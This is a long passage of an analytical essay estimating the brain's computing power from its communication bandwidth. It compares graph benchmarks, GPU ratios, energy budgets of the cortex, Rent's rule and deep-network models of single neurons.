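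The top TEPS and Linpack scores have also grown at different rates. The top TEPS score rose about 17-fold from Sequoia to the H100 cluster. The top Linpack score rose about 65-fold between November 2014 and June 2026, when the Chinese machine LineShine took the lead with 2.2×10^18 FLOP/s, according to TOP500 (2026). AI Impacts had assumed a constant ratio of TEPS to FLOP/s when it predicted that TEPS per dollar would grow as fast as FLOP/s per dollar.

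Software accounts for much of the variation. Fugaku scored 1.03×10^14 TEPS with its full set of nodes in an early run and 1.37×10^14 in Graph 500 (2023). Fujitsu's *Supercomputer Fugaku retains first place worldwide in Graph500 rankings* (2025) reports that it had reached 2.04×10^14 by June 2025, with slightly fewer nodes. Its processors had not changed, yet using Fugaku to convert the brain's TEPS score to FLOP/s would have given an estimate about twice as high at the start of that period as at the end.

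H100 systems differ even more. On the June 2025 list, MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona reached about 3.5 GTEPS per H100 and Nvidia's Eos cluster about 12, while an earlier run at the data centre that later set the record reached about 31. The record run reached 50. Nvidia attributes the record partly to new software that lets the graphics processors send bundles of short messages directly to one another. Earlier programs sent messages through the ordinary processors, which can handle only hundreds of threads at a time for this task, compared with hundreds of thousands on the graphics processors.

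The single server in the last row scored 1,845 GTEPS, more than Blue Joule did with 65,536 cores. It searched a much smaller graph, with about a billion edges, in 0.6 milliseconds. Reading every edge in that time, at four bytes each, would require more than 7×10^12 bytes a second, far more than such a server's memory can deliver, so the program must have skipped most of the edges.

Skipping edges is a standard technique. Once a search has reached most of the graph, it is quicker to work from the vertices that remain. The program checks each one's neighbours only until it finds one that the search has already reached. The unchecked edges still count towards the score. A brain simulation could not skip connections in this way, because the effects of spikes add together. A computer's score may therefore overstate how many spikes it could deliver, which would offset at least some of the saving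 from sending one message per server.

### Why the result is higher than the V100 comparison

Christiano's comparison with a V100 gave 10^14 FLOP/s or less, and scaling the V100 down to the brain's short-distance bandwidth gave about 10^13 FLOP/s. To show why estimates based on the V100 and Sequoia differ, the table compares the proportional estimate from the V100 with a conversion based on Sequoia for a brain with 10^11 neurons that each fire once a second, send ten bits per spike and reach 1,000 synapses. Sequoia's peak speed is 2×10^16 FLOP/s, or about 850 FLOP/s per TEPS.

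| | V100 | Sequoia | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages counted per second | 10^11 spikes | 10^14 synaptic events | 1,000 times higher |
| Memory bandwidth matched to each message | 1.25 bytes | 177 bytes | 140 times higher |
| FLOP per byte of memory bandwidth | 100 | 4.8 | 21 times lower |
| Brain's FLOP/s | 1.25×10^13 | 8.5×10^16 | 6,800 times higher |

Most of the gap comes from counting each delivery of a spike separately. A spike that reaches 1,000 synapses counts as one message in the V100 comparison but as 1,000 in the graph benchmark, although the copies are identical. Applying AI Impacts' rate of 526 FLOP to each spike instead of each synaptic event would give 5×10^13 FLOP/s, which is within Christiano's limit. However, that would no longer be a conversion from TEPS, because the benchmark counts every edge separately.

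The 177 bytes in the table is the amount of data Sequoia's memory could have delivered in the average time the machine took to follow one edge. Identifying one vertex among 2.2 trillion takes about five bytes. Much of the rest is wasted, because memory delivers data in fixed blocks, often of 64 or 128 bytes, and a search may need only one number from each block. Processors also spend time waiting for messages from other parts of the machine. The conversion therefore treats each arrival of a ten-bit spike as equivalent to the arithmetic Sequoia could do while moving 177 bytes.

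Sequoia did not do that arithmetic. The search doesn't use the floating-point units, but the conversion includes their full Linpack speed in the estimate for the brain. If engineers replaced those units with ones ten times as fast and changed nothing else, Sequoia's TEPS score would stay the same, but the estimate for the brain would rise tenfold. The two H100 rows differ for the same reason. Frontier's estimate is high for a similar reason. It is three times as fast as Fugaku on Linpack but follows edges only a seventh as fast.

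One could instead use the speed at which computers do arithmetic when data movement limits them. The HPCG benchmark solves equations in which most of the coefficients are zero, so processors spend most of their time fetching numbers. According to TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), LineShine reaches 2.2×10^16 FLOP/s on it, which is 1 per cent of its Linpack speed, and Fugaku reaches 1.6×10^16, just under 4 per cent. Dividing HPCG speeds by TEPS scores gives about 80 FLOP/s per TEPS for Fugaku and Aurora and 470 for Frontier. These ratios differ by a factor of six, compared with 22 when Linpack speeds are used. With Fugaku's ratio, the brain would perform between 1.4×10^15 and 5×10^16 FLOP/s. This is less than a sixth of AI Impacts' figures, whereas Fugaku's Linpack speed gave a result four times higher than theirs.

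This arithmetic comes from a different program than the graph search, which takes perhaps ten simple integer operations per edge (a round number, for illustration) to check whether it has reached a vertex and record how it got there. At that rate, the brain's synaptic events would correspond to between 2×10^14 and 6×10^15 operations a second. AI Impacts' rate of 526 assigns each event at least five times as much arithmetic as Carlsmith's mechanistic method allows.

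## Whether brains and machines should balance computation and communication alike

Using a computer's ratio of computation to communication to estimate the brain's computing power makes sense only if evolution and engineers had reason to balance the two similarly. Carlsmith sketches two arguments that they did. The first is that a designer who is good at communication is probably about as good at computation. The second is that every designer has limited resources to divide between the two, and some divisions work better than others.

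### Judging one ability by another

Christiano's comparison with the V100 relies on the argument from skill, which Carlsmith illustrates with cheesecakes. If we know only that Bob's crusts are about as good as Maria's, our best median guess is that they are comparable cooks and that their fillings are about equally good. This inference works because the quality of a crust reflects the cook's skill. If we learned instead that two computers were both green, we would know almost nothing about how their speeds compare, although we would still have no reason to think either one was faster.

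Other evidence about the cooks matters too. If Maria's jelly toppings are much worse than Bob's, her filling may also be worse. For the brain and the V100, the comparisons of memory, power and bandwidth gave estimates up to seven orders of magnitude apart, so evolution and Nvidia's engineers evidently do not differ by one overall level of skill that applies equally to everything they make.

Cakes can also differ because of how bakers spend their budgets, not just because of their skill. Suppose Bob and Maria each have twenty dollars for ingredients, and Bob's crust is better because he bought expensive butter. He then had less to spend on the filling, so his good crust is evidence of a *worse* filling. Computers show both patterns. Nvidia's processors gained arithmetic and bandwidth together from one generation to the next, as they would if the designers' skill were improving. A network switch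 and a Bitcoin-mining chip differ in how their designers spent the budget. The switch moves a lot of data but does little arithmetic, and the mining chip does the reverse. We can't tell which pattern applies to the V100 and the brain just from the fact that the V100 moves more data.

Some research supports treating evolution as a skilled designer. Laughlin and Sejnowski (2003), in *Communication in Neuronal Networks*, argue that evolution optimised the cortex within limits set by geometry, biophysics and energy. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014), in *Neural Computation at the Thermal Limit*, are more cautious. They don't think organisms are optimal in general, but they expect parts of them to be close to it when conditions inside the body have stayed the same for a very long time, and they think this applies to the energy that single neurons spend on communication and computation. This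 fits the budget argument better than the argument from skill, because it concerns how well an animal uses its energy and doesn't imply that brains and graphics processors are equally good.

### Dividing a budget

A production function is a formula that gives a system's performance from its amounts of computation and communication. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Christiano would start with one that has roughly logarithmic returns, where each doubling of either resource adds a fixed amount to performance. He admits that a realistic model would be much messier, because the two resources are not really separate.

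He thinks an even split of the budget is reasonable for a wide range of production functions. If returns diminish, spending half the budget on computation provides at least half the value that computation could provide. Cutting computation from 50 per cent of the budget to 25 would then halve the spending on it, but raise spending on communication by only half, from 50 per cent to 75.

A simple function makes it possible to test this:

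performance = C^a × B^(1−a)

Here C is operations per second, B is bytes per second, and *a*, between 0 and 1, measures how much performance depends on computation. The logarithm of this formula is *a* log C + (1−*a*) log B, so *a* = 0.5 corresponds to logarithmic returns that weight the two resources equally. Performance is highest when a share *a* of the budget goes to computation and the rest to communication. If *a* is 0.9 and the budget is one unit, the best split gives 0.9^0.9 × 0.1^0.1, or about 0.72. An even split gives 0.5, which is 69 per cent of the maximum.

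| *a* | Best split, computation/communication | Even split, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50/50 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 70/30 | 92% |
| 0.9 | 90/10 | 69% |
| 0.99 | 99/1 | 53% |

The last column never falls below half. A similar bound holds for any production function in which having more of a resource does no harm, provided that prices don't depend on how much one buys. An even split of the full budget buys at least as much of each resource as any split of half the budget would, so it never wastes more than half the budget.

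This makes an even split a safe choice for an engineer who doesn't know *a*. But brains evolved through natural selection, which favours variants that do better, so their split could have adapted to the actual value of *a*. If *a* were 0.9, an even split would waste 31 per cent of the budget, or about six watts in a 20-watt brain. The brain takes a fifth of the body's energy, so an animal whose brain did the same work with six watts less would have a real advantage. Selection should then push the split towards 90/10. Christiano's argument that an even split is safe therefore doesn't show that brains have one.

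Selection would also weaken as the split approached the optimum. With *a* at 0.9, a brain that devotes 80 per cent of its budget to computation performs only 4 per cent below the maximum, and one that devotes 95 per cent performs 2 per cent below. If the resources needed per operation and per byte are the same for both, the second brain does almost five times as much computation for each byte it moves. Even a well-optimised brain could therefore have a ratio of computation to communication substantially above or below the ideal.

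### What must match for a ratio to carry over

The budget also has to pay for both resources, and their prices may differ. Let p_C be the cost of one operation and p_B the cost of moving one byte. With a total budget E, the best plan spends *a*E on computation, which buys C = *a*E / p_C operations, and (1−*a*)E on communication, which buys B = (1−*a*)E / p_B bytes. Dividing one by the other gives

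best C / B = a / (1−a) × p_B / p_C.

The best ratio of computation to communication doesn't depend on the size of the budget, which is encouraging for comparing a 20-watt brain with a supercomputer. It depends on how much the system's tasks rely on computation, and on how much of the budget it takes to move a byte compared with performing an operation. The best ratio will be similar in brains and computers only if both factors are similar or their differences cancel out. Suppose *a* is 0.5 and moving a byte in a machine uses as much of the budget as 100 operations. The best machine then performs 100 operations per byte. A brain doing the same tasks should perform 10,000 operations per byte if moving a byte uses as much of its budget as 10,000 operations.

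Prices matter this much because the formula lets a designer substitute computation for communication and vice versa. The roofline model allows no such substitution. A program that performs ten operations per byte needs a machine with a ratio of ten, even if arithmetic becomes cheaper. Under that model, brains and machines would need the same balance if their tasks matched, even if their prices differed. Real systems are probably somewhere in between, since programmers can often reduce traffic by recalculating a number instead of fetching it, but only up to a point.

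Carlsmith suggests using a production function to test claims about the brain. Suppose someone proposes that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^20 FLOP/s while moving only 10^11 bytes a second. One could object that such a brain would be badly designed, because shifting energy and space from computation to communication would improve its performance.

The strength of this objection depends on how much energy an operation uses. Cells power most of their work with molecules of ATP, each of which releases about 10^-19 joules. At one ATP per operation, 10^20 operations a second would use ten watts, and moving some of that power to communication might well help. At a hundredth of an ATP per operation, they would use a tenth of a watt, and there would be almost no energy to move. Christiano expects an operation as useful as a FLOP to take the brain at least ten ATPs. If he is right, the proposed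 brain would need at least 100 watts for computation alone, which rules it out however it balances computation and communication.

### The price of an operation and the price of a bit

Engineers can measure the energy that computation and communication each use in silicon. According to a review by Dally and others, cited in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules (2×10^-14 joules), while fetching them from memory takes about 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much. The two numbers contain 64 bits, so fetching each bit takes about 2×10^-11 joules.

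Carlsmith cites Lennie's estimate that a cortical spike uses 2.4×10^9 ATPs in total, or about 2.4×10^-10 joules. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) reports a lower estimate, 10^-10 joules, from the physicist Karlheinz Meier. The table uses Lennie's estimate.

| Item | Joules | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two 32-bit numbers in silicon | 2×10^-14 | the addition alone |
| One synaptic event | 2.4×10^-13 | a spike's total cost divided among 1,000 synapses |
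| One FLOP on a V100 | 3×10^-12 | the whole chip's power, including data movement |
| One bit fetched from memory in silicon | 2×10^-11 | the fetch alone |
| One bit sent by a spike, at 10 bits per spike | 2.4×10^-11 | a spike's total cost |
| One bit sent by a spike, at 2 bits per spike | 1.2×10^-10 | a spike's total cost |

Moving a bit seems to take about as much energy in a cortex as in a computer, or a few times more. The two kinds of transfer are very different, but the communication method needs this kind of agreement.

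It also needs agreement about the energy used per operation, and here the table is easy to misuse. Dividing the energy per byte sent by spikes by the energy per synaptic event gives 800 events per byte, but this ratio doesn't measure relative energy use. Both figures come from dividing the same 2.4×10^-10 joules, once by 1.25 bytes and once by 1,000 synapses, so the energy cancels out and leaves only the number of synapses a spike reaches for each byte it carries. The V100's 300 watts already include the power used for memory traffic, so adding the energy for fetching data separately would count it twice.

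Lennie's figure also applies only to the cortex. If all 10^11 neurons in the brain fired once a second and used that much energy per spike, they would consume 24 watts, more than the whole brain does. Spikes elsewhere must use less energy or occur less often, probably in the cerebellum's very small granule cells. *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* (2020) describes a fair comparison of the energy used by elementary operations in brains and supercomputers as difficult, even though the energy used by a spike is fairly well understood and goes mostly to pumping sodium and potassium ions across membranes.

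A rough calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the energy each operation uses. In silicon, at the energy figures above, moving a byte takes as much energy as 8,000 additions. In the cortex, moving a byte takes about 1.9×10^-10 joules at ten bits per spike. If a useful operation there uses ten ATPs, the lowest figure Christiano considers plausible, moving a byte takes as much energy as 190 million operations, about 24,000 times the ratio in silicon. Under the formula for the best ratio, the V100's 100 FLOP per byte then becomes 2.4 million. For the 2×10^10 bytes a second that cortical neurons might send, this raises the estimate from 2×10^12 to about 5×10^16 FLOP/s.

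That result is near the top of the possible range, because ten ATPs is the minimum energy per operation. The actual figure could be far higher, and nobody can determine it without knowing what counts as an operation in a neuron. The communication method was attractive because it seemed to avoid that question. Anyone who could answer it could estimate the brain's computing power more directly, without measuring bandwidth, by dividing the energy the brain uses for computation by the energy per operation.

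### How the cortex divides its energy

In principle, an energy budget for the brain could show directly whether evolution produced an even split between computation and communication. Levy and Calvert (2021) drew one up for this purpose in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*. Earlier budgets had sorted the brain's energy use by cellular process, such as maintaining voltages or releasing chemicals, whereas Levy and Calvert asked what each process is for.

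In their view, a neuron computes when it uses its inputs to estimate a hidden quantity, and it expresses the result as the time between one spike and the next. They count the energy used to make the estimate as computation, while communication includes sending the spike along the axon and releasing chemicals at its synapses. A preprint of the work, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, puts computation in the cortex at 0.1 watts and long-distance communication at 3.5 watts. Both figures are for energy available to cells as ATP, so they are not directly comparable with the familiar figure of 20 watts, which is for the energy in the glucose that the brain takes up.

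Levy and Calvert also wrote a formula for how many bits a neuron computes per joule, and varied the neuron's number of inputs. Bits per joule peak when the number of input synapses, multiplied by the fraction of spikes that get across them, is about 2,000, which is close to the value they derive from anatomical and physiological data. The prediction works only if the formula includes the energy used by both communication and computation, which is some evidence that evolution traded one against the other. The evidence is limited because Levy and Calvert chose bits per joule as the quantity that evolution maximised, and because the formula concerns the design of single neurons.

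If the cortex split its resources optimally under the simple production function, spending 35 times as much on communication as on computation would imply that *a* is about 0.03. An even split would then achieve only 57 per cent of the maximum. On these figures, evolution did not produce the split that Christiano argues for.

*Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), the first version of the work, put computation at 0.2 watts and communication at over 20 times as much. The change from 20 to 35 is small for this subject. Changing the definition of computation has a much larger effect, as the next table shows. Its first row uses an energy budget for the cortex by Howarth and others, which Carlsmith cites and which assigns 16 per cent of the energy to spikes, 44 per cent to synaptic processes, 15 per cent to maintaining resting voltages and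 25 per cent to general upkeep.

| Where the line falls | Energy for communication per joule of computation |
|---|---|
| Spikes are communication, synaptic processes are computation | 0.4 joules |
| Levy and Calvert, 2020 version | over 20 joules |
| Levy and Calvert, 2021 | 35 joules |
| Only the final summing at the start of the axon is computation | 50,000 joules |

The last row comes from Levy and colleagues, who were trying to explain why neurons seem so wasteful. By their estimate, recharging a neuron's membrane after each spike takes about 3×10^-13 joules, more than ten million times the thermodynamic minimum for the information the spike carries. Allowing for inhibitory signals and leaks widens the gap about a hundredfold. They argue that most of this energy goes on communication within the neuron, which carries the effect of each synapse to the start of the axon. A cortical neuron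 might receive 5,000 excitatory inputs between spikes, and together they have to raise the voltage there by 16 millivolts. Each contributes about 3.2 microvolts on average, roughly the size of the random fluctuations caused by heat (3.8 microvolts). Levy and colleagues define computation as the adding up of these contributions by the sodium channels that trigger the spike. On that definition, communication takes 99.998 per cent of the energy.

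None of these definitions is wrong. They differ in whether they treat a current flowing down a dendrite as moving information or combining it, and the current does both.

The disagreement is just as large for a chip. If a V100 fetched 10^12 bytes a second at the memory energy figure given above, fetching would use 160 of its 300 watts. The true amount is probably lower, because its memory sits right beside the processor. At 20 femtojoules each, 10^14 additions a second would use only two watts. If only additions count as computation, the chip would use 80 times as much energy fetching data as computing. If everything except fetching counts, including moving numbers around inside the chip, the split is close to even. Christiano says current supercomputers use comparable amounts of energy for computation and communication. He counts movement within chips as communication, so his definition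 of computation is somewhere between these two.

*Brain power* (Balasubramanian, 2021), an accompanying commentary, describes communication as carrying information without transforming it, as the optic nerve does, and computation as transforming an input into an output. Balasubramanian considers Levy and Calvert's idea that neurons are estimators general enough to include most other accounts of what neurons do, and he finds the prediction about synapses interesting. He also thinks later researchers should carefully examine what the analysis assumes about computation and the constraints on living cells. *Towards principles of brain network organization and function* (2024), a review, reports only that "some findings" suggest communication uses more energy than computation, and it calls the division of the brain's energy an open research question.

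A physics calculation makes it more plausible that communication needs a large share of the brain's energy. The essay *Brain Efficiency*, on the forum LessWrong, estimates the energy needed to send signals along wires with the same total length as the brain's axons and dendrites. At an average of 10 bits/s per wire, reliable signalling would take about one watt, and slower or less reliable signalling about a tenth of a watt. If this is right, evolution could not have made communication in the brain use much less energy than it does, however little energy went to computation.

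The audit still doesn't yield a FLOP/s figure for the brain. 0.1 watts could power 10^17 operations a second if each used ten ATPs, but only about 3×10^10 if each used as much energy as the V100 uses overall per FLOP. Knowing how the cortex divides its energy helps with *a*, but doesn't make the energy per operation any less uncertain.

### Similar wiring in brains and chips

Brains and chips do resemble each other in how their wiring scales. In the 1960s, engineers at IBM noticed that the number of wires leaving a block of a circuit grows more slowly than the number of components inside it. The pattern, called Rent's rule, is

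connections crossing the boundary = t × g^p,

where *g* is the number of components in the block, *t* is the average number of connections per component, and *p* is usually between 0 and 1. If *p* is 0.75, a block with 16 times as many components has only eight times as many connections to the outside.

*Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks in Brains and Computer Circuits* (Bassett et al., 2010) tested the rule on the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, MRI-based maps of human brain connections, and a computer chip, and found that all three followed it. The wiring was economical in each case but not as short as it could have been, which suggests that the extra length allowed a richer pattern of connections.

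This is good evidence that evolution and engineering produced similar solutions to a similar problem. Long connections take up more space and energy in both brains and chips, so both keep most of their traffic local. By Rent's rule, larger blocks also have more components for each outside connection, which helps explain why a computer's ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth rises with distance.

However, Rent's rule counts wires and components, whereas the communication method needs bytes and operations per second. Making every component in a chip ten times as fast without changing the wires would raise the chip's ratio of computation to communication tenfold but leave *t* and *p* unchanged. The components also aren't comparable, since one element of a chip may be a simple logic gate, while one point in an MRI map contains many millions of neurons. Two systems can therefore have the same Rent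 exponent and still differ by any factor in how much they compute per byte.

### Making up for missing computation

In Open Philanthropy's notes, Christiano accepts that biological systems might have large amounts of very efficient computation, so the brain could compute far more than its communication suggests. But he argues that if extra computation has diminishing returns when communication is fixed, much of it adds little to what the brain can do. A machine with less computation could then match the brain's overall performance by having more communication.

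A brain that performs 10^20 FLOP/s and moves 10^11 bytes/s would have a million times the computing power of a V100 but a tenth of its communication bandwidth, counting the V100's traffic with its memory. The table shows how many V100s would match this brain under the simple production function, assuming they work together without losses and ignoring how much memory they need.

| *a* | V100s needed | Their combined FLOP/s |
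|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5×10^13 |
| 0.5 | 320 | 3×10^16 |
| 0.9 | 200,000 | 2×10^19 |

With *a* at 0.5, the machine needs only 1/3,000 of the brain's computation. That would be useful because Carlsmith only needs an amount of computation that would be enough to match the brain's performance. The estimate would also be less sensitive to hidden computation in neurons, since multiplying the brain's FLOP/s by 100 would multiply the number of V100s by only ten.

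If *a* is 0.9, extra communication is a poor substitute for computation, and the machine needs a fifth as much computation as the brain. Nobody has measured *a* for the tasks people do, and it may not have a single value. It is effectively 0 for a program limited by memory and effectively 1 for one limited by arithmetic. If arithmetic limits the brain's most demanding tasks, extra bandwidth would not make up for a machine's lack of computation on those tasks.

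Christiano's reply therefore protects the method only if the brain's extra computation is of limited use. Under the pressures described above, evolution would be unlikely to maintain computation that used many resources but did little for the brain. If the computation used few resources, evolution could have kept adding it even when the benefits were small, and the reply would work well. But computation that uses very few resources could also be highly useful for some tasks, and we cannot use the production function to tell these cases apart without evidence about what neurons do with the signals they receive.

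## Whether a few communicated bits can carry much more computation

The number of signals a neuron receives does not determine how much computation it does with them. A short message can describe a problem that takes an enormous amount of work to solve, and the answer may be a single bit. Christiano's example, in Open Philanthropy's notes, is deciding whether any choice of values makes a Boolean formula true. Such a formula joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not".

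With 100 variables there are about 10^30 choices. If the formula has 430 clauses that each mention three variables, and eight bits are enough to identify a variable and show whether a "not" precedes it, the whole formula takes 10,320 bits. A neuron with 1,000 synapses, each receiving one ten-bit spike a second, takes in 10,000 bits a second, so the formula could reach it in about a second. Adding another variable and its share of the clauses would lengthen the message by about 100 bits and double the number of choices. Programs usually do far better than trying every choice, but there is a rough consensus among computer scientists that no program does much better on the hardest formulas.

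Logic therefore sets no upper limit on computation per bit, and no lower limit either, since a neuron could just pass on what it receives. Any limit has to come from facts about neurons, such as their energy supply, which gives a loose upper limit. Carlsmith estimates that the brain's supply is no more than about 2×10^20 ATP molecules a second. If a useful operation takes at least ten ATP molecules, as Christiano expects, the brain performs at most about 2×10^19 operations a second. Dividing by axon traffic of 10^11 bytes a second gives an upper limit of about 2×10^8 operations per byte. That is two million times the V100's ratio of 100, so the energy limit leaves room for a great deal of hidden computation.

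### A deep network that imitates one neuron

In *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, Beniaguev (2023) asked how large an artificial neural network has to be to imitate a single neuron. The thesis includes a 2021 paper he wrote with Idan Segev and Michael London. They imitated an existing computer simulation of a large pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex, rather than a living cell. The simulation includes the shape of the neuron's dendrites and many of its ion channels, and running it means solving thousands of equations.

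They fed random spikes to the simulated synapses for more than 200 hours of simulated time. The artificial network received a record of which synapses had been active over the previous 153 milliseconds. For every millisecond, it had to predict whether the neuron fired and what the voltage was in its cell body.

As a check, they first tried the method on an integrate-and-fire neuron, a much simpler model that adds up its inputs, gradually loses the total, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit imitated it well. Imitating the pyramidal neuron took a network with seven hidden layers of 128 channels each, which accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in voltage. It also rated a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike above a randomly chosen one without a spike 99.1 per cent of the time (a score of 0.991).

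This score is less impressive than it sounds, because most milliseconds contain no spike. If a neuron fires once a second, a network that mistakes 0.2 per cent of the empty milliseconds for spikes predicts two false spikes for every real one. The network imitates the simulated neuron well but not perfectly.

Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which sit at synapses and admit more current when the voltage around them is already high. The effect of a spike at one synapse therefore depends on activity at neighbouring synapses over the preceding tens of milliseconds. When Beniaguev and his co-authors removed these receptors from the simulation, one hidden layer was enough. They trained 137 networks of different sizes, and reaching the chosen accuracy with the receptors present took five to eight layers.

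They also modelled a single branch of a dendrite with nine synapses, which a network with only four hidden units could imitate. One of the four responded most strongly when spikes arrived in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body, whereas a unit that only added up its inputs would respond the same way whatever their order.

### From one neuron to 10^21 FLOP/s

Carlsmith used a 2020 preprint of the paper to estimate the compute needed to run the seven-layer network for every neuron in a brain. The first layer has 128 channels, each combining 35 milliseconds of activity at 1,278 synapses, so it takes 128 × 35 × 1,278, or 5.7 million, multiplications. The other six layers together take 3.4 million. Rounding the total up to 10 million and counting an addition with each multiplication gives 2×10^7 FLOP per millisecond, or 2×10^10 FLOP/s, per neuron. For 10^11 neurons, that is 2×10^21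 FLOP/s.

If the brain really did this much computation, it would perform 2×10^10 FLOP for each byte its axons carry, 200 million times the V100's ratio, and it would exceed the energy limit by a factor of 100. If Christiano's assumption about ATP is right, most of the network's arithmetic cannot correspond to useful operations in the neuron. Carlsmith compares the neuron to a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but could not be used to do a supercomputer's work.

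Some of the excess comes from the network's first layer, where most multiplications are by zero because few synapses receive a spike in any given millisecond. If each synapse received one spike a second, skipping the zeros would cut that layer's computation about a thousandfold and the network's total to about 7×10^9 FLOP/s. Multiplying by 10^11 also treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell, but only about 16 billion neurons are in the cortex, and the brain's many granule cells have comparatively few synapses. Counting only the cortex would lower the original figure to about 3×10^20 FLOP/s.

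Beniaguev and his co-authors call the size of their network an upper bound, since they tried only two general designs. They still suspect the bound is fairly tight, because the same method found a tiny network for the integrate-and-fire neuron. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist then at DeepMind, was less sure. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, he wanted to know, before drawing conclusions from the result, how thoroughly they had searched for a smaller network.

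### A network a thousand times smaller

*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) met the same accuracy threshold on the same simulated data with a much smaller model of a different design. The model's memory is a set of numbers that fade at different speeds. Every millisecond, a small network with one hidden layer updates the memory based on its current state and the latest inputs. In the "branch" version, the model first adds up the inputs from neighbouring synapses, much as a stretch of dendrite might.

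The table compares the models that reached the threshold. The parameter counts are from Spieler and colleagues. The other columns are rough calculations that assume two FLOP per parameter per millisecond, plus a small allowance for tracking each synapse.

| Model | Parameters | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons | FLOP per byte of axon traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer type | about 10 million | 2×10^10 | 2×10^21 | 2×10^10 |
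| LSTM, an older type of network with memory | 266,000 | 5×10^8 | 5×10^19 | 5×10^8 |
| Leaky memory model | 53,000 | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^8 |
| Leaky memory model, branch version | 8,000 | 2×10^7 | 2×10^18 | 2×10^7 |

The estimate fell a thousandfold while the simulated neuron stayed the same, so most of the original figure reflected the network's design. The earlier network has no memory, so it reprocesses a long stretch of past input every millisecond, whereas a neuron's voltage and chemistry carry the effects of past input forward.

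Even the smaller model of the neuron is not simple. The estimate of 2×10^18 FLOP/s is still 20 times the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range. Spieler and colleagues found that their model needed 10 to 20 memory values, many more than simplified neuron models usually have, and that it became considerably less accurate when they removed the hidden layer. Memory that faded over about 25 milliseconds was the most useful.

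Accepting less accuracy might reduce the computation needed much further. Carlsmith lists a 2018 model by Ujfalussy and others that sums a neuron's inputs and applies a single nonlinear function to the total. It predicted the voltage of another simulated pyramidal neuron with over 90 per cent accuracy. Nobody knows whether the remaining error matters. Carlsmith points out that someone could predict a lot about a conversation, such as its volume and who speaks when, without being able to produce a meaningful sentence. A neuron model could likewise predict most of a neuron's behaviour but still miss the part that matters for the task.

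The models in the table also recalculate everything each millisecond, which may be unnecessary. Christiano suggests collecting a neuron's inputs over a longer period and then working out all its spikes at once. In a circuit with loops, the program could wait only as long as a spike takes to travel, because after that the neuron's own output could affect its input. If that delay were five milliseconds, the program would recalculate a fifth as often.

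### Whether the extra complexity is useful

Christiano's main reply is that complicated behaviour in a neuron may add little to what a brain can do. His example is the Hodgkin-Huxley model, which represents the ion channels that produce a spike. It takes about 10^6 FLOP/s per neuron, compared with 5,000 to 13,000 for an integrate-and-fire model. In Open Philanthropy's notes, he says it is hard to describe any function for which the Hodgkin-Huxley model's extra features make it a useful building block.

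This is a reasonable point about the mechanism of the spike, but Beniaguev found the complexity in how dendrites combine their inputs. Detecting the order in which spikes arrive could be useful, for example in telling which way something is moving. The reply still partly applies, because four simple units were enough to imitate the branch that detected this order. If a few such units can do the same job, a computer can get the benefit without simulating the biophysics.

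Spieler and colleagues also tested their model on Pathfinder-X, where a program receives an image one pixel at a time, about 16,000 in all, and must determine whether a line connects two points. Their model was right more than 70 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, and many models based on transformers, the design behind most language models, did no better than that. However, the model needed more memory values and longer memories for this task than for imitating the neuron. The result is some evidence that slow memory and nonlinear combination of inputs are useful, but it doesn't show that a cortical neuron has enough of either to solve such a problem.

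Dendrites also use energy to produce their own spikes, which estimates of axon traffic leave out because they stay inside the neuron. Carlsmith cites recordings from living animals in which dendrites produced five to ten times as many spikes as cell bodies did. Spikes that use so much energy probably serve some purpose, but that purpose may be learning. Marblestone expects dendrites to help carry the error signals that guide changes to a neuron's synapses, and he doubts that this takes an extreme amount of computation.

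The shape of a dendrite limits how complex its computation can be. Dario Amodei, another technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that most dendritic computation adds up the inputs to part of the tree and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. Since branches only merge on their way to the cell body, a neuron cannot have more of these functions than it has inputs. Carlsmith gives an example with 1,000 inputs, at one FLOP per addition and ten per nonlinear function. Modeling the neuron as a single point takes 1,010 FLOP, and modeling it with ten branches takes 1,120. Even with as many branches as inputs, the total is only about 12 times that of the single-point model.

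Without the tree structure, any synapse might interact with any other, and the amount of computation could grow with the square of the number of synapses. Marblestone found the argument plausible but noticed that the seven-layer result seemed to conflict with it. The branch version of the leaky memory model reduces the conflict, because adding up the inputs from neighbouring synapses first reduced its accuracy only slightly.

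The tree limits the work in each update but not the number of updates. A neuron with 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike a second gets about one spike per millisecond, and adding that spike's effect to the voltage takes one FLOP. Recalculating ten branches every millisecond would take more than 100 FLOPs each time. This is why Carlsmith considers dendrites probably the largest uncertainty in the compute needed to model when neurons fire, even though he finds the tree argument persuasive.

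### Weights that stay where they are used

A brain can perform a lot of computation per byte even if its neurons are simple. Each synapse stores its own weight, so a spike that reaches 1,000 synapses sets off 1,000 weighted inputs without any weight having to move. The number of operations per byte is

FLOP per byte = (synapses reached × FLOP per arrival) / bytes per spike.

The firing rate cancels out, so uncertainty about it does not affect the ratio. The next table uses ten bits per spike. At the two bits that Zheng and Meister report, every entry would be five times as high.

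| FLOP per arrival | Spike reaches 1,000 synapses | Spike reaches 10,000 synapses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 FLOP per byte | 8,000 |
| 10 | 8,000 | 80,000 |
| 100 | 80,000 | 800,000 |

Dividing Carlsmith's median estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s by 10^11 bytes a second gives 10^4 FLOP per byte, which is 100 times the V100's ratio. Even the lowest ratio in the table, which assumes that a synapse only adds its weight to a voltage, is eight times the V100's.

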